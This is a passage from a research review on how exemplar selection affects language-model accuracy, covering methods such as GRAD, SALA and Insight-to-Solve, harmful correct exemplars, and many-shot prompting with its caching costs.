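$L$ is the average negative log-probability of the correct answer's tokens, so the first part approaches 1 as the model becomes more confident in that answer. $R_{\mathrm{acc}}$ is 1 if the model's own answer is correct and complete, and 0 otherwise. The last part increases with the number of exemplars, $n$, but drops to 0 if there are more than four. With two exemplars, a correct answer and $L=0.25$, the reward is 0.8 + 1 + 1 = 2.8. Four exemplars would add 2 points, twice as much as a correct answer, so the reward strongly favours exemplars short enough for four to fit into 300 tokens.

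One test question asks for the total cost of a $40 sandwich and a second that costs "thrice as much". When given exemplars retrieved from a pool, about half-price dinners and a restaurant bill, the model divided by three and answered 53.33. GRAD generated a problem about a $3 coffee and a cake at three times the price, then a problem with the same structure about a notebook and pencils. With these exemplars, the model correctly answered 160.

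On GSM8K, the benchmark most similar to the training data, GRAD raised Qwen2.5-14B's score from 72.8% zero-shot to 90.9%. It raised the scores of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B by less than a point each and lowered those of two 3-billion-parameter models. Gabouj and colleagues infer that larger models make better use of exemplars.

There may be a different reason, because without exemplars the 14-billion-parameter model did worse than its 7-billion-parameter relative on five of the six test sets.

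| Test set | 7B, zero-shot | 14B, zero-shot | 14B with GRAD | Gain for 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 83.9% | 72.8% | 90.9% | +18.2 |
| DRAW (algebra word problems) | 36.5% | 30.5% | 40.5% | +10.0 |
| MathQA, five categories | 44.8% | 27.7% | 57.0% | +29.3 |
| DeepMind basic maths | 67.8% | 58.9% | 72.2% | +13.3 |
| MMLU, five science and logic subjects | 62.2% | 48.3% | 65.3% | +17.0 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 87.7% | 91.1% | 91.6% | +0.5 |

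The larger model gained 10 points or more on exactly the five sets where it had trailed the smaller one, and almost nothing on ARC, where it was ahead. The likely cause is the 256-token limit on each solution. A model that writes long solutions hits the limit before it reaches an answer, and short exemplars lead it to write less. Gabouj and colleagues report that GRAD led to shorter solutions and fewer cut-off ones than retrieved exemplars did.

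Retrieved exemplars alone raised the 14-billion-parameter model to 83.9% on GSM8K, and exemplars from its untrained version raised it to 84.1%, so more than half of GRAD's 18-point gain needed no special training. In tests by Pushkin and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B reached 90.9% zero-shot, matching GRAD's score with a model twice the size.

GRAD may still be useful to someone who pays per output token, because it produces shorter solutions. But its results on Qwen2.5-14B are weak evidence that exemplars improve a strong model's reasoning, since the length limit probably accounts for much of the gain. Zero-shot baselines also depend on the set-up. Llama-3.1-8B scored 86.1% on GSM8K in the tests by Cheng and colleagues, 81.4% in those by Pushkin and colleagues and 78.2% under GRAD's length limit, a spread of about 8 points that is larger than the gain from most selection methods.

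### Selection on models released in 2026

Researchers still test many new selection methods, including DiSP from Wang and colleagues, only on models from 2024.

Ji and colleagues included DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large model from 2026, in their tests of SALA, which matches exemplars by their sequence of operations. The table shows averages over GSM8K, SVAMP (simpler arithmetic problems), CommonsenseQA and StrategyQA, each from five runs. GPT-4 judged whether the answers were correct, so a strict extraction rule did not distort the scores.

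| Selection | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80.4% | 81.8% | 87.4% |
| Top-k | 80.3% | 82.7% | 89.8% |
| DPP | 79.4% | 82.1% | 89.2% |
| SALA | 82.8% | 85.2% | 91.4% |

Top-k's lead over random exemplars was largest on the strongest model, at 2.4 points, and held on all four benchmarks. SALA's lead over random exemplars also grew, from 2.4 points on Llama-3-8B to 4.0 on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Both leads should have shrunk if selection stopped mattering as models improved. The DPP did slightly worse than top-k on all three models, so these results don't support choosing diverse exemplars on these tasks.

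Ji and colleagues did not test a zero-shot prompt, however, so it is unclear whether good exemplars improved DeepSeek-V4-Pro's reasoning or only avoided a drop in accuracy that random exemplars may have caused. Random exemplars lowered accuracy for all three models in the tests by Pushkin and colleagues. On GSM8K, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 94.5% with random exemplars and 96.9% with top-k exemplars, and its zero-shot score could plausibly be anywhere between 94% and 98%.

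The small gains that Song, Li and Xu found on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash have the same limitation. Qiu and colleagues did include zero-shot scores for 2026 models, but they didn't test any selection methods.

No published study appears to have tested MMR on a large model released in 2026, or to have compared any per-query selection method with a zero-shot prompt on one. No one appears to have published a direct rebuttal of Cheng and colleagues' results either. The largest model they tested dates from 2024.

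## When do well-matched exemplars make a model worse?

In school and competition mathematics, exemplars mostly left the accuracy of instruction-tuned models unchanged. The reported effects are worse for reasoning models, which are trained further, usually with reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers, to write a long reasoning trace before they answer.

### What developers advise

Guo, Yang and colleagues at DeepSeek report in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that few-shot prompting "consistently degrades" their model's performance. They recommend describing the problem directly and specifying the output format instead. They don't give scores with and without exemplars, so the size of the loss is unclear.

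OpenAI gives milder advice for o3 and o4-mini, its 2025 reasoning models. *Reasoning best practices* recommends trying a prompt without examples first, then adding a few if the output has to meet complex requirements. The examples should match the instructions very closely, because discrepancies may produce poor results. OpenAI also advises against telling these models to "think step by step", which they already do. That phrase added 30 points on GSM8K in 2022, but OpenAI now warns that it can sometimes lower performance.

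Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers Claude Fable 5.2, still lists examples among the most reliable ways to control format, tone and structure, even though that model's reasoning mode is always on. Anthropic adds that worked examples affect how Claude reasons about similar problems. It suggests writing each one as a problem, the method to apply and the expected answer, which is much shorter than a full reasoning trace. It also recommends that examples be relevant and diverse, the two qualities that MMR balances. Diversity is meant to keep Claude from picking up unintended patterns.

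Anthropic's earlier *Multishot prompting* page recommended three to five examples and said that "More examples = better performance". Its later *Best practices for prompt engineering* says that examples "aren't always necessary" and that Claude 4.x models pay very close attention to their details.

Google Cloud's *Include few-shot examples* describes exemplars mainly as a way to control formatting, phrasing and scope, and advises always including clear instructions with them. OpenAI's general guide, *Prompt engineering*, suggests showing a diverse range of inputs and gives labeling product reviews as an example. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, the guidance for its newest models, does not mention few-shot examples.

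These recommendations conflict less than they seem to. Most are for people building products, who often need a particular format or tone. DeepSeek's warning comes from evaluating R1, usually on whether its answers are right.

### Exemplars written by DeepSeek-R1

One possible reason for DeepSeek's result is that the exemplars in standard benchmark prompts date from weaker models and are worse than what a reasoning model writes on its own. Wang, Liang and colleagues tested this in *From Harm to Help* by using DeepSeek-R1's own reasoning traces as exemplars. For each test question, they retrieved the nearest neighbours by embedding from a pool of 114,000 solved problems in maths, science, code and puzzles, and put them into the prompt with their traces.

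Three small Qwen3 models (up to 8 billion parameters) and two R1 distillations (7 and 32 billion) all did worse with exemplars than without on both benchmarks, and the drop grew with the number of exemplars.

| Benchmark | Loss with one exemplar | Loss with three exemplars |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | about 6 to 16 points | up to 35 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 1 to 5 points | 4 to 8 points |

AIME 2025 has only 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 points. The models got about two to five fewer questions right with one exemplar, and up to ten or eleven fewer with three. Wang, Liang and colleagues report averages over five runs, but with so few questions a 6-point loss in one model could still be due to chance. Chance is much less likely to have lowered the scores of all five models on both benchmarks, although the models answered the same questions and so are not independent tests.

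The result for the distilled models is the most surprising. They had learned to reason from R1's traces, so the exemplars were in a familiar style. If in-context learning works like a few extra steps of training, as one theory holds, more traces of the same kind should have helped, or at least done no harm.

Length may explain part of the loss. The experiments limited the prompt and the model's reasoning to about 32,000 tokens combined. The trace and answer in an average AIME exemplar took up about 6,900 tokens, so three exemplars would leave roughly 11,000 for the model to solve its own problem. By comparison, Guo and colleagues allowed R1 up to 32,768 tokens per answer during training. The longest trace had 13,813 tokens, and three that long would not fit. GPQA exemplars were less than half as long, and GPQA losses were smaller. But a single AIME exemplar left about 25,000 tokens, so lack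 of space is a less convincing explanation for the loss from one exemplar. Wang, Liang and colleagues mention that long contexts may confuse the model, but they do not report how often it ran out of space.

### Copied steps and lost strategies

Wang, Liang and colleagues trace the harm to two kinds of failure. In "semantic misleading", the exemplar looks so much like the query that the model treats them as the same problem and copies the exemplar's steps. In "strategy transfer failure", the exemplar contains a useful method, but the model doesn't extract it or applies it wrongly.

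Wang, Liang and colleagues' main example of copying is a problem about eight-digit numbers that use each of the digits 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. The exemplar also used the digits 1 to 8, but its task was to make two four-digit numbers as close as possible. Its solution split the digits into two groups with sums near 18. The model then concluded that the digits in odd positions and those in even positions must each add up to 18, which the researchers count as a mistake.

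That conclusion is correct. Divisibility by 11 requires the two sums to differ by a multiple of 11. The digits add up to 36, so the difference must also be even, which leaves 0 or 22. A difference of 22 would need sums of 29 and 7, but four different digits add up to at least 10, so both sums must be 18. The model may still have copied the step without justifying it, or forgotten that the last digit must be even.

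A chemistry case is more convincing. In both the exemplar and the query, the task was to put compounds in order. The exemplar's solution used a simple rule about how crowded each molecule is. The query was about benzene rings with groups attached, and the model used another simple rule, that every group that makes the ring less reactive directs new groups to the same ("meta") positions. Halogens such as chlorine break this rule. But overlooking this is a common mistake, so the model might have made it without the exemplar.

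An astronomy question illustrates the second kind of failure. The chance that a planet passes in front of its star, as seen from Earth, is roughly the star's radius divided by the size of the orbit, $a$. Kepler's law gives $a\propto M^{1/3}P^{2/3}$, where $M$ is the star's mass and $P$ the orbital period. Suppose planet 1 has a third of planet 2's period and orbits a star of the same radius but twice the mass. The ratio of their chances is then

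$$\frac{a_2}{a_1}=\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{1/3}\times 3^{2/3}=\left(\frac{9}{2}\right)^{1/3}\approx 1.65.$$

The exemplar used Kepler's law to compare orbits, which is the main step the query needed. The model instead assumed that the chance was inversely proportional to the period and answered 3. In another case, the exemplar turned a seating rule into a list of forbidden pairs. The query's rule was that nobody may have neighbours on both sides, which forbids three occupied chairs in a row, but the model forbade any two people from sitting next to each other.

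The paper illustrates both failures with selected cases and does not count how often each occurs. If copying is the main problem, selection by similarity may make it worse, because it favours exemplars that resemble the question. The experiment can't confirm this because it didn't compare matched traces with random ones, and any long trace might have done as much harm as a closely matched one.

### Insight-to-Solve

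Wang, Liang and colleagues first tried a simple fix. They let the model read the exemplars while it reasoned, then removed them before it wrote its answer. If $D$ is the set of exemplars, $x$ the query, $z$ the model's reasoning and $y$ its answer, an ordinary few-shot prompt gives

$$p(y,z\mid x,D)=p(z\mid x,D)\,p(y\mid x,z,D).$$

The fix replaces the last factor with $p(y\mid x,z)$, so the exemplars can affect the answer only through the reasoning. This did better than ordinary one-shot prompting but still did worse than zero-shot prompting, so at least some of the harm seems to happen during the reasoning.

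Their main method, Insight-to-Solve (I2S), also keeps the exemplar's solution out of the model's sight while it reasons about the query. It uses one exemplar per query and takes three steps:

1. The model compares the exemplar's question with the query, without trying to solve the query. It might note that both involve remainders but that only the query has a condition about even numbers.
2. The model reads this comparison and the exemplar's reasoning trace, and writes down the techniques that should carry over.
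3. The model solves the query with the help of these notes. The prompt no longer contains the exemplar's solution, so there are no steps to copy.

A longer version, I2S+, then refines the reasoning for up to three rounds. In each round, the model suggests possible errors and ways to check them, picks the most promising suggestion and revises its reasoning.

I2S raised GPT-4.1's score on AIME 2025 from 34.0% to 48.0%, or about four more questions out of 30. With I2S, o1-mini, a reasoning model, gained 2.7 points on AIME, less than one question, and 1.7 points on GPQA. OpenAI does not class GPT-4.1 as a reasoning model, so its larger gain is weak evidence about how reasoning models use exemplars.

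### Exemplar or extra computation?

I2S calls the model three times, and a model that gets several attempts usually does better even without exemplars. To measure this effect, Wang, Liang and colleagues had the models answer each question three times and took the most common answer. They compared I2S+ with a vote over 32 answers. Another baseline, self-refinement, has the model criticise and rewrite its own answer for a few rounds. None of these baselines uses an exemplar.

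| Benchmark and model | Zero-shot | Self-refinement | Vote of 3 | I2S | Vote of 32 | I2S+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, R1 distillation 7B | 42.0% | 45.3% | 46.7% | 48.0% | 52.0% | 51.3% |
| AIME, R1 distillation 14B | 50.0% | 56.7% | 51.3% | 54.0% | 62.0% | 60.0% |
| AIME, Qwen3-1.7B | 36.0% | 34.7% | 39.3% | 41.3% | 44.7% | 42.7% |
| GPQA, R1 distillation 7B | 51.3% | 54.1% | 53.1% | 53.3% | 55.7% | 55.2% |
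| GPQA, R1 distillation 14B | 59.5% | 60.7% | 59.5% | 59.6% | 60.3% | 63.0% |
| GPQA, Qwen3-1.7B | 39.0% | 40.6% | 40.1% | 40.3% | 41.9% | 42.4% |

On AIME, I2S beat zero-shot prompting by 5.1 points on average, and a vote over three attempts beat zero-shot prompting by 3.1. Extra attempts can therefore account for about 60% of I2S's gain, which leaves 2 points, or less than one question, for the exemplar. On GPQA, I2S beat the three-attempt vote by at most 0.2 points on each model. Self-refinement did better than I2S in four of the six rows.

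I2S+ trailed the vote of 32 on all three AIME rows and led it on two of the three GPQA rows. Its scores are slightly inflated, because the paper's main comparison uses the best refinement round for each model and benchmark, chosen on the test questions. The 7B model, for example, scored 55.2% on GPQA after one round and 54.1% after three.

The best evidence that the exemplar contributes something comes from a set of open-ended general questions, on which the 14-billion-parameter distillation scored 57.7% zero-shot, 61.2% with self-refinement and 66.6% with I2S. However, GPT-4.1 both wrote the reference answers and judged the responses, so the score measures agreement with GPT-4.1. The two smaller models gained 2 points or less on the same questions.

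The paper gives no voting baseline for GPT-4.1, so the source of the model's 14-point gain is unclear. One could test this by running I2S with a random exemplar, or by asking the model to list helpful techniques without any exemplar. If accuracy stayed the same, the gain would come from planning before solving, not from the retrieved problem. The current results suggest that I2S removes most of the harm from a long exemplar and perhaps adds a small benefit.

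### A correct exemplar can still be harmful

Qiu and colleagues approach the problem from the other side, by changing exemplars in ways that keep them correct. They distinguish an exemplar's correctness from its usefulness. An exemplar is correct if its answer is right for its question, which can be checked without a model. Its usefulness depends on the model, the queries and the other exemplars in the prompt. If $D$ is the exemplar set and $\mathrm{err}$ the model's error rate on the queries, the usefulness of exemplar $i$ is

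$$\mathrm{err}(D\text{ without }i)-\mathrm{err}(D).$$

If the error rate is 10% without the exemplar and 14% with it, its usefulness is −4 points, however correct it is.

In their sentiment experiment, Qiu and colleagues edited film-review sentences to reverse their meaning and changed the labels to match. For example, "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful" (positive) became "I can't say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful" (negative). As a control, they replaced the exemplar sentences with neutral facts such as "The sun rises in the east." The table shows accuracy on ordinary SST-2 queries, averaged over 100 random runs, when all 32 exemplars in the prompt were of one kind.

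| Model | Zero-shot | Original exemplars | Edited exemplars | Neutral facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 96.4% | 100.0% | 56.9% | 85.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2% | 98.9% | 66.0% | 95.1% |
| Gemma-4-2B | 100.0% | 99.8% | 83.2% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 92.0% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.4% | 100.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

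Correct exemplars harmed the smaller models more than irrelevant sentences did, and left all but the two largest models in the table well below their zero-shot scores. This is likely because a small model partly overlooks the "can't", so 32 pairings of "wonderful" with "negative" teach it the wrong rule. Size isn't the only factor, since Llama-2-70B fell to 87.6% and Llama-2-13B only to 97.3%.

The edited exemplars became useful when the queries were edited in the same way. On edited queries, Qwen3.5-9B scored 84.5% zero-shot, 46.1% with the original exemplars and 93.9% with the edited ones. The original exemplars, which are ordinary correct examples, lowered its score by 38 points on queries that contained a twist the exemplars lacked. Edited exemplars beat original ones on edited queries for 11 of the 15 models. The exceptions include the two smallest Gemma-4 and Qwen3.5 models, which did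 even worse with edited exemplars than with the originals, so matching the style of the queries was not enough for them.

Qiu and colleagues describe this as a change in the mixture of evidence in the prompt. They give each exemplar a weight $w_i$, its influence on the answer, and call the total weight of the edited exemplars $m$. Removing edited exemplar $i$ lowers that share to

$$m_{-i}=\frac{m-w_i}{1-w_i}.$$

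With 16 edited exemplars among 32 and equal weights, $m$ is 0.5, and removing one edited exemplar lowers it to 15/31, or about 0.48. If a higher $m$ raises the error rate on ordinary queries, each edited exemplar has negative usefulness for those queries, though it has positive usefulness for any queries where a higher $m$ lowers the error rate. The formula fits the results but doesn't explain them, because Qiu and colleagues did not measure the weights. They call it an abstraction, not a full account of the mechanism.

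### Model size and difficulty

Qiu and colleagues added distracting facts to the exemplars for ProverQA logic problems, and the harm depended on difficulty. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when they altered all eight exemplars.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.4 | −4.8 | −5.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +1.1 | −2.8 | −6.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | +0.2 | −1.8 | −5.0 |
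| Gemma-4-31B | −0.3 | −0.7 | −1.3 |

The altered exemplars generally did no harm on easy problems and the most harm on hard ones, but some models didn't follow this pattern. For example, Gemma-4-31B barely changed, and Gemma-4-2B lost 5.9 points on medium problems but gained 1.5 on hard ones.

On the hard problems, altered exemplars were usually still better than none. Qwen2.5-14B, for example, scored 67.6% with them and 56.5% zero-shot. Only three of the 12 models fell below their zero-shot scores, and two of those also did so with the original exemplars. The alterations usually removed only part of the benefit of exemplars here, whereas in the sentiment experiment they made some models score much lower than they did zero-shot.

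Qiu and colleagues added irrelevant numbers to math word problems, such as the weight of some marbles in a question about how many there are. They tested only Llama-2 models, from 2023, with 16 exemplars. On the complex problems, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 50.5% to 28.2%, while the two larger models did not get worse. On the simple problems, the smallest model lost 9.4 points and the largest lost 6.4, while the middle one did not get worse. These results fit the idea that small models struggle to ignore distractions, but they are weak evidence about current models.

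The Qwen3.5 models in these experiments ran with their reasoning mode off, so the study does not show whether altered exemplars would mislead a model that reasons at length before answering.

### What this means for selecting by similarity

The edits that made exemplars harmful barely changed how similar they looked. On SST-2, the cosine similarity between original and edited sentences averaged 0.92. When Qiu and colleagues used BM25 to rank the exemplars for each query, the top eight from the original and edited pools overlapped by 93%. On the hard logic problems, the overlap was 85%. A selector that relies on shared words would therefore choose almost the same exemplars whether they help or harm.

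Close look-alikes may do more damage than looser matches. Qiu and colleagues tested edited sentences that were much longer than the originals and looked less like them. When only some of the exemplars were edited, these longer edits reduced accuracy less than the closely matching ones did. This supports the suspicion that surface resemblance makes a model more likely to rely on a misleading exemplar, though the test covered only sentiment classification.

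EPR and CASE learn from a model's answers, so they could in principle reject an exemplar that is correct but harmful. EPR's training scores roughly measure how useful an exemplar is by itself, while CASE's trials also reflect how the exemplars in a set interact. Neither Wang, Liang and colleagues nor Qiu and colleagues tested a selector of this kind. Wang, Liang and colleagues retrieved exemplars only by similarity, and in their main experiments Qiu and colleagues chose at random which exemplars to alter.

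## Does selection matter when a prompt holds hundreds of exemplars?

GPT-3's context limit left room for about 20 exemplars of 100 tokens each. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, accepts two million tokens, enough for 20,000 such exemplars, which is far more than the GSM8K training set contains. Researchers call a prompt with tens to thousands of exemplars "many-shot". When every solved example fits, there is nothing to select, and finding enough examples to fill the prompt may become the harder task.

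### Four selection rules against random exemplars

In *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models*, Baek, Lee and colleagues tested how much selection helps when a prompt holds hundreds of exemplars. They used 18 datasets: translation from English into six languages, three summarisation datasets, four multiple-choice reasoning tasks, and five classification tasks. The models were Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B, which can read 128,000 tokens. They started with one exemplar and doubled the number until they ran out of examples or context space.

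They compared random exemplars with exemplars chosen by four rules. One rule took the query's nearest neighbours, and another took one example from each cluster of the pool. The other two used a language model's difficulty ratings, one to order exemplars from easy to hard and the other to keep only hard ones.

Testing four selection rules on three models and 18 datasets gives 216 comparisons with random choice. With 64 exemplars, selection did significantly better in 18 of them. If there were no real differences, a test at the usual 95% level would still give false positives in about 5% of the comparisons, or about 11.

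| Task | Comparisons | Wins for selection | Wins expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 72 | 2 | 3.6 |
| Summarisation | 36 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Reasoning | 48 | 3 | 2.4 |
| Classification | 60 | 13 | 3.0 |
| All | 216 | 18 | 10.8 |

If the test was two-sided, chance would produce only half as many wins, about 5 in all. Either way, the wins beyond chance are almost all in classification, where the clustering rule did best, with six wins out of 15. Baek and colleagues ran each translation and summarisation set-up only three times, so their test could easily have missed small gains.

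Any gains that the test missed were probably modest. On 15 of the datasets, Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 57.4 with random exemplars and 58.6 with whichever rule turned out best on each dataset, which flatters selection. Adding 1,500 synthetic exemplars, written and screened by Gemini itself, raised the average to 60.1. (The 5% gain that the paper reports is relative.)

The reasoning results provide little evidence about worked solutions, because the main prompts asked only for the answer. In a side test, exemplars with reasoning steps changed accuracy by between −0.9 and +2.7 points.

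### Why random exemplars catch up

Choosing relevant exemplars still helped when the prompt held only a few, but the gap between selection rules narrowed as the number grew. Baek and colleagues explain the narrowing by coverage. They treated each example's embedding as a point and measured the volume of the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the points. In almost every dataset, the hull of 64 exemplars already spanned over 80% of the full dataset's volume, so better selection could add little coverage.

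Hull volume is a rough measure. The hull of 64 points has no volume in 64 or more dimensions, and embeddings usually have hundreds, so the figure must describe embeddings reduced to fewer dimensions. The hull also depends only on the outermost points, so a prompt can span most of it and still contain no exemplar close to a particular query, or none with the query's label. Even 64 exemplars are too few to cover all 77 banking intents, which may be why selection kept an advantage in classification.

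The gap between selection methods narrows partly because larger sets drawn from the same pool overlap more. The banking pool in this study had 385 examples. Two random sets of 64 share about 11 examples, while two random sets of 256 share about 170. As the prompt approaches the size of the pool, all selection methods produce nearly the same set of exemplars.

### Retrieval's shrinking lead

Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024) found the same narrowing in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, though retrieval usually kept a small lead over random exemplars. They tested open models with about 7 billion parameters, mainly versions of Llama-2, on five classification datasets and one dialogue summarization dataset. On banking requests, BM25 retrieval's lead fell from 51.5 points with one exemplar to 4.9 points with 1,500.

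The table shows accuracy with the largest number of exemplars they gave each model, which was up to 2,000 for the Llama-2 version.

| Dataset | Labels | Llama-2 (80,000 tokens), random | BM25 | Qwen2.5-7B, random | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 6 | 90.0% | 92.7% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
| TREC, fine-grained | 50 | 77.2% | 81.4% | 81.2% | 88.0% |
| NLU (spoken commands) | 68 | 86.9% | 89.5% | 88.6% | 90.4% |
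| Banking | 77 | 88.0% | 93.0% | 88.0% | 91.6% |
| CLINC150 | 151 | 89.3% | 93.8% | 92.8% | 93.2% |

Bertsch and colleagues report that using one random set loses no more than 5 points. That holds for the Llama-2 version but not for Qwen2.5-7B on fine-grained TREC. Each dataset has only 250 test questions, so a lead of 2 or 3 points on one dataset could be chance, but chance is less likely to explain BM25's lead in all ten comparisons. On the summarization tasks, retrieval sometimes did worse than random selection.

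A short prompt of retrieved exemplars could also match a very long prompt of random ones. The original Llama-2 has a 4,096-token context window, enough for about 100 banking exemplars, and reached 93.2% with BM25. The 80,000-token version reached at most 88.1% with random exemplars. The short retrieved prompt also did better on three of the other four classification datasets.

One explanation is that the model itself retrieves the useful exemplars from the prompt. To test this, Bertsch and colleagues divided the exemplars into blocks. Each block could attend only to itself, the two blocks before it and the first block, while the query could attend to everything. With blocks of 50 exemplars, a Llama-2 model kept 95% of its normal accuracy on banking requests. The exemplars apparently don't all need to attend to one another, as long as the query can attend to the useful ones.

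Neither study tested MMR or a DPP. In the first study, the clustering rule ignored the query, and in the second, both retrievers scored exemplars one at a time. Redundancy should matter less in a long prompt, because a near-copy no longer displaces a more useful exemplar. CEIL's results are consistent with this, since its DPP added little when it chose up to 50 exemplars. Both studies tested models from 2024 or earlier. Bertsch and colleagues tested two of the strongest models of that year, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, but only on CLINC150 and without comparing selection methods. Accuracy levelled off early, and part of the gain came from the models inventing fewer labels.

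### The cost of a new prompt for every query

As a model reads a prompt, it stores some numbers for each token and uses them, through attention, when it processes later tokens. If the next prompt begins with exactly the same text, the model can reuse these numbers instead of recomputing them. This reuse, called prompt caching, is why a fixed exemplar set saves computation. Per-query selection changes the text near the start of every prompt, so the model has to process nearly the whole prompt each time.

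*Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Golchin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) estimates computation from the number of token pairs that attention compares. For example, a prompt might have 200 exemplars of 100 tokens each and a 100-token query.

| Exemplars | Calculation | Pairs per query |
|---|---|---|
| All chosen for the query | 20,100² | 404 million |
| All fixed and cached | 20,000 × 100 + 100² | 2 million |
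| 180 cached, 20 chosen for the query | 18,000 × 2,100 + 2,100² | 42 million |

The fixed set takes about 200 times less attention computation per query. Building its cache requires computing attention over 400 million token pairs, but only once. Actual bills may differ by less, because attention is not the only computation and companies may also charge for cached tokens.

Golchin and colleagues propose the mixed prompt in the last row, a large cached block of random exemplars followed by the query's 20 nearest neighbours. They tested it on Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash with 50 to 200 exemplars. It matched full similarity selection on the datasets where that did best, and beat it on an inference dataset and on MetaTool, where the model decides which software tool to use. On MetaTool, similar exemplars gave almost no gain over zero-shot prompting, but random ones helped. Fully random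 prompts caught up with similarity selection on three of the four datasets, but even 200 exemplars weren't enough on fine-grained TREC. Another version of the method replaces the random block with exemplars near the centres of clusters of test questions, which assumes the queries are known in advance.

It may also be possible to cache exemplars separately and still choose new ones for each query. *AdapShot* (Ou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) processes every pool example once, stores the results, and joins them in whatever order a query needs. Because the stored results include each token's position in the text, it adjusts them with a rotation that takes little compute. It also adds exemplars in batches until the model's confidence is high enough to answer. With this method, Qwen2.5-7B ran about five times as fast as with 512 exemplars processed in the ordinary way.

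However, an exemplar that the model processes alone does not attend to the other exemplars, and Bertsch and colleagues saw accuracy fall close to zero when blocks held fewer than ten exemplars. The accuracy figures in *AdapShot* do not show whether this matters, because the set-up seems to have handicapped the model. Qwen2.5-7B scored 45.6% on GSM8K zero-shot, about half of what Pushkin and colleagues measured.

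### Tasks where retrieval keeps its lead

*Refract ICL* (Akula, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2025), which also used Gemini 1.5 Pro, provides the clearest evidence that selection can still matter with many exemplars. With up to 2,000 exemplars, retrieval still beat random choice on two word-labelling tasks, one with flight requests and one with biomedical articles. The table shows scores from 0 to 1 on three tasks, with exemplars retrieved by TF-IDF, a word-overlap score similar to BM25.

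| Task | Zero-shot | 1 random | 1 retrieved | 100 random | 100 retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating technical documents into Japanese | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Detecting counterfactual statements | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Labelling words in flight requests | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

In translation, one retrieved exemplar worked about as well as 100 random ones, and the advantage of retrieval did not shrink as the prompt grew. The advantage almost disappeared on counterfactual statements, a task with only two classes. Baek and colleagues found almost no gain from relevance in translation with the same model, but they translated general sentences. Technical documents reuse terms and markup, so a retrieved exemplar can supply the exact words a query needs. The table omits the spread across random draws, so the smaller gaps are uncertain.

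Retrieval also kept a substantial lead at higher exemplar counts in *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), which used a Mistral model to sort illicit online promotions into several categories.

Another option is to choose a better fixed set, which keeps the savings from caching. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching*, first train a few artificial prompt tokens on the whole training set with a small model. For each example, they record the gradient, the direction in which that example pushes the tokens during training. They then search for a set of exemplars whose average gradient is as close as possible to that of the whole training set.

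With 128 exemplars, this raised the average over nine datasets from 53.2% to 58.1% on Qwen2.5-72B. Two datasets, MNLI and a set of shell commands, accounted for about 70% of the gain. On five commercial models, including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, the gain was between 1.3 and 2.3 points.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison with 1,024 exemplars on the four largest datasets. The advantage of chosen exemplars over random ones fell from 15.7 points to 3.9 on MNLI, and was under 0.2 points on two datasets for translating English into formal notation. Qwen2.5-72B's score on MNLI fell from 77.3% with 128 chosen exemplars to 58.9% with 1,024. *From Few to Many* (2025) likewise reports that adding exemplars improves performance on some tasks and lowers it on others, and that a few influential exemplars can account for much of the gain from a long prompt.

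### Many worked solutions

Most of these tasks call for a label, a translation or a formal command. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) used up to 128 exemplars with worked solutions and found that choosing similar ones could hurt performance. They gave five open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters the exemplars most similar to the query, the least similar ones, or an unselected set. The most similar exemplars worked best on banking requests, but did worse than both alternatives on geometry and number theory problems from MATH and on questions about detective stories. Chung and colleagues argue that two problems can look alike but need different methods. Wang, Liang and colleagues described the same problem for reasoning models given a single exemplar.

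Findings on exemplar order also differ. Baek and colleagues found that order made no difference, and Bertsch and colleagues found that it mattered less as prompts grew. With worked solutions, however, accuracy varied more between random orders as the number of exemplars rose. Chung and colleagues therefore arrange exemplars so that the path through the exemplars' embeddings has few sharp turns. On geometry with 64 exemplars, this raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 75.4% to 80.8%, the largest gain in the paper. With 128 exemplars, where order should have mattered most, the gain was 0.2 points.

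Reasoning models, unlike the others, generally improved as the number of worked solutions grew. Qwen3-14B's accuracy on geometry rose from 66.2% with 16 exemplars to 73.1% with 128, and its reasoning became 24% shorter. These exemplars used the benchmark's own solutions, which are much shorter than the DeepSeek-R1 traces that had lowered accuracy in earlier tests.

To see whether the models were learning from the solutions, Chung and colleagues replaced every exemplar's solution with the first one's but kept each exemplar's own correct answer. On 479 geometry problems with 128 exemplars, Qwen3-14B's score fell by 2.5 points (12 problems) and Qwen3-8B's by 1.3 (6 problems), drops small enough to be chance. Going from 16 to 128 exemplars still raised Qwen3-8B's score by 8.1 points with the copied solution, compared with 9.4 with the real ones, so most of its improvement came from something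 other than the solutions. GPT-5.2, the newest model they tested, did not improve on geometry with the longer prompt, scoring 76.0% with 16 exemplars and 75.8% with 128.

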